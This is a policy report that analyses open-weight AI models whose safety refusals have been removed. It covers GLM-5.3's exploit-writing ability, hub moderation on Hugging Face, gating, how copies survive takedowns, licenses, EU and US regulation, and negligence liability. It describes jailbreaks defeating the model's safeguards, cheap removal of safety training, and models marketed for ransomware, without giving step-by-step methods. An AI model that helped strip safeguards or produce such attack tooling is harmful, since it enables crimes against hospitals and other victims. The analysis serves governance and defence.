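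GLM-5.3 failed about seven times in eight on the first test and far more often on the second, but an attacker can run it repeatedly and needs only one working exploit. In another trial, an Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day, which took less than an hour of the researcher's attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

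Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in portraying open-weight rivals as dangerous. Other evaluators, however, also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable:

- CAISI published its own assessment on September 17. Fasano and colleagues cite its finding that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking.
- Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model was more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).
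- The security company Irregular gave it 13 simulated attacks, each with several stages, and it completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model.

GLM-5.3 reached roughly the level of Mythos Preview about five months later, which fits AISI's earlier estimate of the gap between open-weight and closed models.

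The published GLM-5.3 is an original model, which complicates using it as evidence about modified copies. Its safeguards are already weak, so removing them would give an attacker relatively little beyond what the original provides. Removing safeguards would add much more harm with an equally skilled model whose refusals usually held.

### Whether attacks have followed

Security researcher Joshua Saxe was worried even before GLM-5.3 came out. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he argues that no single task holds most cybercrime back, so criminals would gain most from AI that helps with many tasks at once. He describes attackers who run a model privately and manage teams of AI agents to break into networks, stay there and spread.

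In April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into criminals' hands (quoted in Lambert, 2026). Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argues in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that such fears were exaggerated. He wrote in early October that criminals had been able to download a comparable model, GLM-5.3, for more than a month, and that there was little public evidence of much change. He concluded that even an accidental release of Mythos would have sped up existing trends rather than transformed the risk.

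Later that month, there was a rush of announcements about critical flaws in widely used software, which some people called "Black October". News of a major security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance followed. On October 30, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was "nervous about it", and that he was not a cybersecurity expert.

Neither event is conclusive. An announced flaw is not an attack, and defenders use capable models to find flaws so they can fix them. Lambert himself considers the cryptocurrency industry a poor indicator of new harm because thieves have targeted it for years.

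Lambert also points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox. A criminal would still have to get people to visit the page. Irregular's results suggest that GLM-5.3 can sometimes carry an attack through several stages, but it completed only three of the 13 scenarios.

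Lambert's evidence counts against predictions of immediate catastrophe, because widespread disruption would be obvious whichever model the attackers used. It is less useful for judging whether attacks have increased gradually. A month is a short time for criminals to adopt a tool and investigators to report the results. Attackers who run a model on their own machines also leave no records with a provider, and their victims may have no way to tell which model wrote the code. Few attacks would therefore be publicly tied to GLM-5.3, even if criminals used it regularly.

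A commentary in Lawfare assumes such models will spread. It calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to concentrate on securing computer systems. That may be right in the long run, but delaying their spread can still be valuable. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws while Anthropic was restricting access to it.

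### What a ready-made copy adds

Criminals can remove safeguards themselves. Sokhansanj cites a team that stripped most of the safety training from a model with 70 billion weights for less than $200, with 2024 technology. Automated tools have since made the work easier, and some criminals can avoid it by choosing a model with weak refusals. A skilled group would therefore save little time or money by downloading a company's published copy.

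Less skilled people might benefit more from a ready-made copy. The newcomers on underground forums were asking for instructions, and application developers favored models they could install with one command. A ready-made copy could attract people who would never have removed the safeguards themselves. But if a registry already offers several similar models, one more makes little difference to less skilled people either.

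Suppose a security company publishes a modified model and 50 people use it for fraud. If 45 of them would otherwise have used another model that was just as good, the company's copy has enabled only the other five to use AI for fraud. Even those five might have committed the fraud without AI, though more slowly or less convincingly. Counting all 50 users would therefore greatly overstate the harm the copy added.

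Like a leaked model, a copy adds more harm when there are few substitutes, for example because the base model is very large or the company has trained it further. The first modified version of a very capable model could also give criminals access sooner, since they would otherwise have to wait for somebody else to make one.

No one appears to have measured how much harm modified models add compared with the originals. Researchers could give some volunteers a modified model and others the original, then compare how well they complete harmless stand-ins for criminal tasks. They could also study what happens when a popular copy disappears. The copy was probably adding little if the applications that relied on it switch to another model within days, and more if some of them shut down.

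## What model hubs allow and take down

A modified model can disappear from a hub because its uploader deletes it or because the hub takes it down. Hugging Face can remove almost anything it hosts, but it has left thousands of modified models in place.

### What Hugging Face prohibits

Hugging Face's content policy comes closest to covering modified models in two clauses, which prohibit content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". Both appear in *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, a page from ConductAtlas, an independent service that archives companies' policies.

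It is unclear whether a model with its refusals removed was "designed" for break-ins. Someone studying safeguards and someone planning to attack computers could both remove refusals and end up with nearly identical weights. If "designed" refers to the maker's purpose, a moderator has little evidence of it beyond the maker's own description.

The clause on malicious code is also hard to apply. A model does not attempt anything until a user gives it a request, and a broad reading would cover the original GLM-5.3, which can write exploits. Hugging Face probably meant the clause more narrowly. ConductAtlas shows both clauses under the heading "Platform Abuse, Security Violations and Spam", alongside bans on cryptocurrency mining and on offering rewards for likes. Both clauses seem aimed mainly at people who attack or exploit the site, for example by uploading a file that infects whoever opens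 it.

Hugging Face has a stricter rule for sexual material involving children and for pro-terror material. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* quotes a requirement that uploaders take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that their content could be used to generate either. Because the rule depends on risk rather than the maker's purpose, it could cover a general-purpose modified model that answers requests about child abuse. However, ConductAtlas labels the rule as applying to Australian users, so it may not apply to everyone.

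Hugging Face also reserves the right to moderate other kinds of content as machine learning develops, according to ConductAtlas. Its *Terms of Service* (2022) let it remove content at its "sole discretion" if it has a concern, so it could take down any modified model without changing its rules.

Besides removing a model or suspending an account, Hugging Face can ask the uploader for changes, lower the model's ranking or add a warning tag, according to ConductAtlas. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), the company wrote that it preferred to help users and uploaders settle conflicts themselves, "intervening only when necessary."

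Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that reporting a repository opens a public discussion. This lets the uploader respond, but it works poorly for leaks, because a security company that reported a stolen copy of its model would publicly reveal where to find it.

### The removed GLM-5.3 model

In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a modified version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had marketed as "abliterated for offensive cyber". In November Stokel-Walker reported that the same creator still had several models on the site advertised as unrestricted or abliterated. One was another modified GLM-5.3, which users could download after accepting conditions. The creator claimed this version refused only 7.5 percent of harmful requests.

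Another account offered a GLM-5.3 derivative "built for offensive cybersecurity". Its makers claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware and keyloggers (programs that record what a person types).

Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left others. The removed model's marketing may explain the decision, since it came close to stating a prohibited purpose, but the model whose makers boasted of ransomware had similar marketing and stayed up. Perhaps nobody had reported the ransomware model. A spokesperson said the company finds violations partly through user reports, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

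If marketing does decide these cases, the rule is easy to evade. A creator can upload the same weights again under a blander name.

Taking down the modified version probably did little to keep hacking ability from criminals, who could still download the original GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past the original's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. The modified version would mainly have saved attackers the effort of using those techniques.

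Clearer wording might not lead to many more removals, because Hugging Face also enforces some of its clearer rules unevenly. Its policy forbids sexual content made without a person's consent, but an audit by the nonprofit AI Forensics found that seven of the nine most popular image-editing tools on the site would undress a woman when plainly asked (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). Only 3 percent of the audited tools had any moderation.

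The size of Hugging Face is only a partial excuse. It hosts more than 3 million models (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*), too many for any staff to examine. But 10a Labs found its 12,360 repositories largely by searching for words that suggest missing refusals. At ten minutes each, one full-time employee could read all of their pages in about a year, and a second could keep up with the roughly 1,000 new ones a month. The two employees would miss models whose makers did not advertise the missing refusals.

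### The argument over hosting

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that such models are "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but he objects to distributing the modified models to everyone without restriction. He suggests somebody may need to discuss this with Hugging Face.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, calls those safeguards "censorship". He says that removing them "turns a model into an answering machine" and does not mean that anyone will use it for harm. He is right that the change reveals little about a user's intentions. But Woodward's objection is about the minority of users who would misuse a model that they could not or would not have made themselves. Nobody has measured how large that minority is.

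The researcher Andrew Arditi says he feels "a bit torn". In 2024 he and his colleagues discovered that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request. Their research on how safeguards work became the scientific basis for abliteration. Taking down models would not undo that, because the method is public.

A hub can host some modified models and refuse others. Hugging Face wrote in its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* that it considers where a model came from, how its developers handle it and how people have used it. By that standard, a named security company that documents its model and limits access would have a better case than an anonymous account advertising ransomware. The difference would matter less once someone copied the company's model to a page where anyone could download it.

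### Other hubs

Ollama seems at least as permissive in practice. Its registry offers the Dolphin family by default, as 10a Labs notes, so Ollama evidently does not exclude a model just because it lacks refusals.

ModelScope, the Chinese hub, seems to carry some uncensored models despite government regulation. Chinese content rules also cover political speech, so a model such as R1 1776 could face more restrictions on ModelScope than on Hugging Face, even though it still refuses most requests about illegal activity.

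GitHub, which mainly hosts software, has more explicit rules for AI projects. It bans projects that encourage or suggest making child abuse material, terrorist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. Its moderators consider how a project is configured and marketed. That approach would help them assess an application built on a modified model, since the application's instructions often reveal much more about its purpose than the weights alone.

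### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

On September 3, 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the sale was expected to close in the first half of 2027. By early December 2026, no one had reported that it had closed.

The agreement does not appear to have changed the content policy, which is dated April 10, 2025. ConductAtlas last captured the policy on October 21, seven weeks after the announcement, and had recorded no change.

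Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that the site would keep supporting open-weight models "from every model builder." The promise covers who may publish, so Nvidia could restrict modified models without breaking it. Nvidia benefits when more people run models on its chips, so it has a reason to keep the hub open. But Nvidia is a larger target for regulators and lawsuits than Hugging Face was, which might make it more cautious.

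### What a gated repository stops

A gated repository has a public page, but users must request access before they can download its files. Hugging Face's *Gated models* explains that users must share their username and email address with the model's author, who can also ask for other information. The author can review each request or let the site approve everyone automatically. Automatic approval is the default for a group of gated models, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*.

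Automatic approval mostly deters casual downloads. Someone without an account may not bother to create one, though a person with bad intentions can use a throwaway email address. Automatic approval also gives the author a list of users, which could help the author warn them about a fault or trace a leak.

Manual review can stop more people, because the author can check whether an applicant works for a real security company. However, Hugging Face grants access only to individuals, not to whole organizations. An employee who changes jobs could keep the files, and could also keep the access unless the author finds out and withdraws it.

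Neither setting controls what people do after downloading. Suppose a security company approves 40 testers, and one of them uploads a compressed copy to an open repository. Anyone can then download the model without applying, and may never see the company's conditions. If each tester had a 2 percent chance of doing this, the chance that at least one would do it is 55 percent. Meta approved access to LLaMA case by case, and the model still leaked in 2023.

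Hugging Face describes sharing early research models before a wider release as a common use of gating. Gating suits those models because a leak would only make them public sooner. It is weak protection for a modified model that a company never wants made public, and each additional person approved for access weakens it further.

### Why copies survive takedowns

Suppose hubs try to remove every copy of a model and succeed with each copy 90 percent of the time. With three copies, the chance of removing them all is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent, which leaves a 27 percent chance that at least one survives. With 10 copies, that chance rises to 65 percent.

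These numbers of copies are realistic. In the 10a Labs survey, an original and its compressed copies filled 3.4 repositories on average, and about 10 for the producer with 192 originals. The Venice model and its 73 copies fill 74 repositories.

| Copies, including the original | Chance that at least one survives | Average number left | Success rate per copy needed for a 90% chance of removing all |
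|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 3 | 27% | 0.3 | 96.5% |
| 10 | 65% | 1 | 99.0% |
| 74 | Over 99.9% | 7.4 | 99.9% |

The 90 percent figure is an illustration, and the calculation assumes that each copy is removed or missed independently of the others. A moderator who searches for a model's name might instead find all the copies or miss them all. If 10 copies were always removed or missed together, the chance of any surviving would be 10 percent instead of 65. Copies on different hubs are closer to the independent case, because each hub makes its own decision.

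The calculation also leaves out copies on private computers, which no hub can delete and their owners can upload again. In 2025 Civitai, a site for image-generating models, changed its rules and deleted at least 50,000 models that imitated real people. Users then re-uploaded some of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The roughly 5,000 models in that article would be at most a tenth of those deleted. Users may have saved others elsewhere, but the takedown seems to have made many harder to find.

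Hugging Face's terms also allow copies of a model to outlast the original. They give every user an irrevocable license to use the site to copy and alter whatever others post publicly. If a company closes its account, Hugging Face tries to delete the company's own repositories within 90 days, but not copies that other users made. A company that regretted publishing a model would have to ask Hugging Face to remove those copies, and Hugging Face could refuse.

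A takedown can still be useful when a copy survives. Applications that install the deleted model by name stop working for new users until a developer finds the surviving copy and updates the instructions. The delay might discourage people with a passing interest, but probably not a fraudster who already has the file.

### Acting against large redistributors

A hub could also try to limit new copies. Three accounts made about half of the compressed copies that 10a Labs found, so the hub could start with a few redistributors. If those three accounts had been absent and nobody had replaced them, the average original would have had about 1.1 compressed copies instead of 2.4. In the 90 percent example, that would lower the chance of a surviving copy from about 30 percent to about 20 percent.

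The effect on convenience might be larger. 10a Labs argues that a model isn't practically available to application developers at scale until someone has compressed and mirrored it.

A large redistributor, the account that made 936 of the copies, disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models after 10a Labs had collected its data. It is unclear whether Hugging Face removed the account or the owner deleted it. 10a Labs writes that the models persist as downstream copies but gives no number. Researchers could search for other copies of the same models to find out how many became unavailable and how quickly other accounts replaced the rest. The results would be better evidence about action against redistributors than any calculation.

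How much enforcement affects lawful users depends on whether a hub removes accounts or individual models. Banning the student who converts models of all kinds would remove about 70 ordinary models for every modified one, and people who rely on the ordinary ones would have to find replacements.

10a Labs reports that modified models make up 80 percent of the largest redistributor's output, which makes that account look like a better target for a ban, but the figure may be too high. The same table lists the student's share as 6 percent, although 364 modified copies out of more than 26,000 models is about 1.4 percent. 10a Labs may have calculated these shares from only some of each account's models. If so, banning the largest account would also remove more ordinary models than the 80 percent figure suggests.

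Hugging Face could instead ask redistributors to stop compressing modified models. The largest account's software could probably skip any model whose name or description includes a word such as "uncensored". But this filter would also catch some unmodified models, as 10a Labs' keyword search did, and it could exclude models changed only to remove political censorship. Producers could avoid the filter by leaving out such words, and users would then know less about what they were downloading.

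Even an accurate filter would inconvenience some lawful users. A small university laboratory that studies refusals may need a compressed copy because it cannot afford to run the full-size model. The laboratory could compress the model itself, and a security company could share its model with clients through a private repository. The filter would not affect the unmodified open models that Boudier recommends to defenders. Asking redistributors to skip modified models would therefore inconvenience lawful users much less than banning accounts that also supply thousands of ordinary models.

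## Licenses and AI regulation

A hub controls only what it hosts, but the developer of the original model can set license conditions that also cover copies on private computers. Some licenses forbid removing a model's safeguards, but several capable models have licenses that let anyone do so. AI regulation adds few limits, mainly because many of its duties depend on the amount of computing used to train a model, and removing refusals takes very little.

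### Permissive licenses

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT license, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*. This widely used license lets anyone use, change, sell and republish the model, as long as copies keep the copyright notice and license text. It has no terms about refusals, so removing them from the model doesn't violate the license.

GLM-5.3 came in two versions. The smaller one, GLM-5.3 Flash, has about 320 billion weights and uses the MIT license, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The full model has 753 billion weights and its own license. *GLM-5.3*, a review of the release by the IT company noze, describes that license as almost word for word the MIT text, with an explicit right to retrain the model and make new models from it.

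Z.ai added one condition. A company that sells access to the model as a service must pass a Z.ai security review if it and its affiliates took in more than $10 billion over any twelve months. The condition applies only if customers get meaningful control over the model's inputs, settings or training data. Modifying the model doesn't affect whether a review is required, so a small company could sell a modified version without one.

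Sun Media's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026) reports that a startup removed the refusals from Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and now markets the modified model for hacking work and for testing AI systems. The startup removed them on August 31, 2026, six days after Z.ai published the weights. It says its models still won't write sexual content about children or material about self-harm. Z.ai's license did not require the startup to keep those limits.

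### Licenses that restrict use

Meta's licenses for its Llama models are stricter. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires users to obey the law and follow the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*. That policy requires them to tell end users about any known dangers of their systems and forbids them to intentionally remove safety measures.

Meta's clause seems to rule out safeguard removal, but there is some room for argument because it appears in a list of ways to break the law or violate other people's rights. A security company that modifies Llama to test a consenting client's network could say that it does neither. Meta could reply that the clause covers removal for any purpose. A cautious company would probably avoid the dispute by starting from a model under the MIT license.

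Companies based mainly in the European Union have no license to modify Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, because Meta does not grant them the usual rights.

Meta also tries to make its terms apply to everyone who later receives the model. Its *Llama 2 Community License* (2023) requires anyone who passes on the model, or something made from it, to include a copy of the agreement. The Llama 4 license requires every copy to include a notice and any model built from Llama 4 to have a name beginning with "Llama". *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* points out that Google's terms for its Gemma models similarly require people to give every recipient the agreement.

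These terms bind later recipients most clearly when each of them sees and accepts the agreement. Someone who downloads a copy without the agreement may never have accepted it. Copyright could still restrict that person, but it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights, since a training program sets the numbers and no human author chooses them. If copyright does not protect weights, Meta would have to rely mainly on its contract with whoever shared the copy without the agreement.

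### How license terms get lost

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, examined the licenses of 1.6 million models, 364,000 datasets and 140,000 software projects. When developers built a model into an application, they replaced restrictive license terms with a permissive license 35.5 percent of the time.

That figure probably overstates the number of violations. A project's license may cover only its own code, and many applications download the model separately during installation. A programmer can put such code under the MIT license without giving away any rights to Llama. Users may still be misled, because they see the permissive label.

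*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* counted 162 types of license on Hugging Face and found a similar drift between models. Derived models tend to have looser terms than the models they came from, even where this may violate the original license. The paper attributes the drift to pressure toward openness, which it says outweighs developers' fear of legal action.

Suppose a company modifies a Llama model and labels its license correctly, but a redistributor then compresses the model and selects "Apache 2.0" from the license menu. The wrong label does not cancel Meta's terms, since the redistributor cannot give away rights it never had. But the next person to download the model sees a license with no restrictions on use and has little reason to look further. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) treats a change from a restricted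 AI license to an ordinary one as an incompatibility that software can look for along a model's lineage.

Software can correct some of these errors. Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype that checks almost 200 license clauses and can resolve 86.4 percent of the license conflicts in applications. It would help people who want to comply, but it would not stop uploaders who don't care about the license terms.

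*Don't Trust the Label* (2026) advises owners who need others to comply to combine a license with contracts or gated access, because "a restrictive license is not enforcement." Mistral's mild response to its 2024 leak suggests that developers do not always want to enforce their rights.

A license that bans safeguard removal mostly affects the organizations that are easiest to hold to account, because a registered company has a name, assets and perhaps a lawyer who reads licenses, while an anonymous account has little to lose. Even a company that obeys the ban may just switch to GLM-5.2 and modify that model instead.

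### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The European Union's AI Act places most duties for general-purpose models on the provider, normally whoever develops a model and supplies it in the EU under their own name, even if they are based outside the EU. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Providers of such models must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

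The Act does not specify when someone who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes the provider of the new model only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification used more than a third as much computing as went into the original.

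A common estimate of training compute is 6 × weights × tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model performs about two operations per weight to process each token, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. For a model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, the test works out as follows:

| Quantity | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
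| Threshold for a modifier | One third of the original | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Retraining on 10 million tokens | 6 × 70 billion × 10 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ |

The company retrains the model on 10 million tokens, roughly the text of 100 novels. That is about two millionths of the 5 trillion tokens it would need to reach the threshold. A smaller model would not change this fraction, because the number of weights appears in both calculations and cancels out. Abliteration involves no retraining, so almost nothing counts toward the threshold.

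If a modifier neither knows nor can estimate how much computing the original model took, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations for most models. The retraining in the example would still use about one eight-thousandth of that.

The European Commission accepts that few modifications meet its threshold today and expects more to do so as people use more computing to modify models. Its *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way to let most developers build on existing models without excessive regulation. That makes sense for a company that teaches a model its product catalog, but it works badly for safeguard removal, which can greatly change a model's behavior with very little computing.

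The wording leaves some room to treat safeguard removal differently. The test is whether the change significantly affects the model, including its systemic risk, and the compute figure is only an indication of that. Someone could argue that removing a very capable model's refusals has such an effect. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and its FAQ treats the one-third figure as the rule, so a company that relied on that figure would have a strong defense.

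The Commission's reasoning may matter more to the original developer. The Commission would place duties on those who make large modifications to systemic-risk models, partly because the original developer could not reasonably foresee how such changes would affect the model's risks. Removing safeguards is a common, small change that takes few resources, so a developer can easily foresee it. This suggests that the developer of a systemic-risk open-weight model should consider safeguard removal in its risk assessment before publishing the model.

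The EU amended the Act in July 2026. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, reports new deadlines and new bans but no change to the one-third test. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, so whether an organization counts as one now has financial consequences.

### A test based on consequences

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg argue that compute alone is too crude a measure. They cite research showing that retraining a model on a small amount of data can change its behavior significantly and unexpectedly. They imagine an organization that retrains a systemic-risk model on hate speech and creates a much more dangerous chatbot. If only original developers had duties, nobody would have to test the new model or reduce its risks.

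Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third threshold and add a structured check for risks. If the check found a major new risk, the modifier would become a provider, however little computing it had used. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reports that they count "jailbreaking and related interventions" as substantial modifications. Safeguard removal would very probably count as one too.

This would close the gap more directly than a lower compute threshold. A threshold low enough to include 10 million tokens of retraining would cover many harmless projects and still miss abliteration. The drawback of this approach is that people would have to judge their own models. A company that removed only political censorship might reasonably conclude that it had added no major risk, but a careless company might conclude the same after removing all safeguards.

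Becoming a provider would also add only limited duties. Under the guidelines, a modifier has to document only the modification. If the original model poses no systemic risk and the modifier publishes its version under a free and open-source license, it doesn't have to do even that. It would still need a copyright policy and a summary of the data used for retraining, but neither requirement would restore the model's refusals or limit who can download it.

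The duties to assess and reduce risks apply to systemic-risk models. Training the model in the worked example took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, below the 10²⁵ threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Unless the Commission designated it as a systemic-risk model, treating the modifier as a provider would add paperwork and little safety. For a model above the threshold, the modifier would have to meet these duties, which would be hard while releasing the weights publicly.

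Some modifiers would escape these duties under either test. The Act covers models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", even for free, so it probably leaves out many hobbyists. The guidelines treat the person who uploads a model, not the hub that hosts it, as its provider.

### Duties on AI systems

The Act separates models from AI systems, which combine a model with other parts such as a user interface. A company that builds a chatbot on a modified model is responsible for the chatbot, however little computing the modification took. Its duties depend on what the system does:

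| What a company offers in the EU | Main rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| A new chatbot | Users must know that they are dealing with AI | August 2, 2026 |
| A system that can make sexual images of children, or of identifiable people without their consent | Banned if this is its purpose, or if it is a foreseeable result and reasonable safeguards are missing | December 2, 2026 |
| A system for hiring, education, law enforcement or certain other sensitive uses | Full duties for high-risk systems | December 2, 2027 |

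The rule on sexual images comes closest to a legal requirement to keep refusals. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the rule and lists refusal training, filters and usage restrictions among the safeguards a provider could use. A company that stripped the refusals from an image generator and offered it in an app would need other effective safeguards. The ban covers images, video, audio and similar material, so a model that writes only text probably falls outside it, even if it writes abusive stories about children. Other criminal laws may still apply to such stories.

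The ban applies where a system's design makes such material a foreseeable result "without requiring significant technical modification". This seems to protect an original developer whose safeguards fail only after someone alters the weights. But automated tools can now remove refusals with little effort, and a court might consider that change significant because of its effect or minor because it is so easy.

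The ban covers systems, so a company that uploads only weights could claim that it has supplied a model, not a system. The regulation's discussion of how providers should correct misuse mentions open-source releases, which weakens that argument. Where national law permits, the regulation also allows people to use a system in red teaming to check whether it complies with the ban on child abuse material.

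The rule for people who modify high-risk systems is different and does not depend on compute. Hacker and Holweg explain that someone who changes such a system becomes its provider if the original safety assessment did not cover the change and the change affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. For example, a customer who buys software that ranks job applicants could become the provider of the whole system by removing the model's refusals, including its refusal to judge people by ethnicity, even if this takes only a few minutes of computing.

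The new provider would have to state how accurate the system is. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) argues that a measurement of one trained version does not describe the next, and stripped models sometimes perform worse than the originals, so the new provider could not safely reuse the seller's figure. Since the 2026 amendment, the seller normally has to tell the new provider about known limitations and failures.

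Marketing can also make a system high-risk. Mayer Brown describes draft guidance that treats a system as intended for high-risk uses if it is presented as broadly useful without excluding them. A service advertised as answering any request could fit that description. Its owner could probably avoid the classification by excluding hiring, policing and similar uses in its terms, but that would not limit requests for malware.

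### The United States

The United States has no federal policy requiring developers to build particular safeguards into their models, according to Sun Media. A company that removes safeguards therefore breaks no such federal rule, although using the model to commit a crime is still illegal. After the startup released its modified GLM-5.3, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research organization, objected that American companies were selling dangerous capabilities without any regulation.

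An executive order from June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, as Lawfare noted in an October 2026 analysis. Sun Media reports that the framework does not cover open-source models. This is hard to check because the administration was refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information. Covering open-weight models would help only indirectly, since the government would see the original model before anyone had modified it.

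The government has stronger powers over models that companies run themselves. Lawfare reports that the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. A similar order might shut down a startup's hosted service, but not copies that people had already downloaded.

State laws focus on the largest developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Later retraining counts toward that total, but the developer must have used that much computing itself. The threshold is about 24 million times the computing needed for the retraining in the worked example. The act's main duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, fall on developers with annual revenue above $500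 million. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also targets large developers of frontier models.

Besides safeguard removal, these thresholds can miss the development of very capable models. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four ways to build one while staying under a compute limit, including retraining a smaller model. Governments also depend on developers to report their own compute figures, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which found no independent technical way to verify them in the EU, the United States or Britain. Someone who only removes refusals has no need to underreport, because the true figure would be far below every limit.

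### Britain and China

In Britain, AISI tests models before release by agreement with their developers, and no statute requires developers to take part. The institute can warn the developer of an open-weight model that the model's refusals are easy to remove, but it cannot stop the release for that reason. A company that modifies the model afterward has not agreed to any tests.

China regulates generative AI more directly, but Zhang finds in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning* that its rules lack a specific way to assign responsibility when a third party retrains a model. This gap matters outside China too, because Chinese developers such as Z.ai publish many of the models that people modify. A foreign company that strips safeguards from GLM-5.2 is likely to be subject mainly to the law where it operates, and the model's MIT license gives Z.ai no contractual ground to object.

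## Liability when someone else misuses a copy

A company that obeys a model's license and falls outside AI regulation can still be sued if a stranger uses a copy to hurt somebody. There is no well-known case against the maker of a modified model over a stranger's crime, so the outcome would probably depend on general rules about negligence, defective products and aiding crime.

### The bank and the hospital

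In January 2027, a bank's security team downloads a public model and removes its refusals to test the bank's own network. A copy leaks. A redistributor compresses it, a hobbyist merges it with a coding model, and a criminal uses the merged model to write ransomware and attack a hospital. The hospital loses $5 million, and a patient suffers a permanent injury because the attack delays an operation.

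The copy could leak if a contractor keeps it on an unencrypted laptop and a thief finds the file and posts it online. Or the bank could publish the model itself by uploading it to Hugging Face under its own name, free of charge. The victims could sue the criminal in either case, but the criminal may be impossible to find or have no money. The bank is easy to find and can pay. It does business in the EU, Britain and the United States, so its liability depends partly on whose law applies.

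### Duty and foreseeability

Negligence is the main claim against someone whose carelessness has harmed another person. The victim must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. In an article abstract on The ALI Adviser, a site of the American Law Institute, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for liability over general-purpose AI models and argues that it can address both poor security for weights and open-source release. That would include both versions of the bank's story.

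American law imposes a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property. According to an article in Lawfare, a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. The patient's injury clearly falls under this duty. The hospital has a harder case because much of its loss is money, and courts often refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial losses. It would probably argue that its locked records count as damaged property. English courts are also reluctant to hold one person liable for another's crime, with exceptions such as when the defendant created the danger.

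Foreseeability usually requires only that the bank could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not this particular criminal or hospital. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests that foreseeability may protect AI developers, because autonomous agents can cause harm in ways that are hard to predict. That would help the bank very little, since a person chose the target and directed the attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that highly motivated criminals may strip safeguards from open-weight models, so a security team that had already stripped them could hardly argue that the misuse was unforeseeable. The bank could at least argue that the theft in the leak was unlikely, but it has no such argument for the publication, because it intended strangers to have the model.

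### Reasonable care

Some scholars treat conduct as negligent when the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss exceeds the burden of avoiding the harm (P × L > B). This test is disputed, as *The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes, but it helps show which facts matter.

Suppose encrypting the contractor's laptop costs $100, and an unencrypted copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a $5 million attack that would not otherwise happen. The expected loss is $500, so the bank should pay for the encryption. If equally good models are so common that the chance is only one in a million, the expected loss falls to $5, and under the formula the bank no longer has to encrypt the laptop to prevent such an attack. These probabilities are invented, and a court would have little basis for estimating them.

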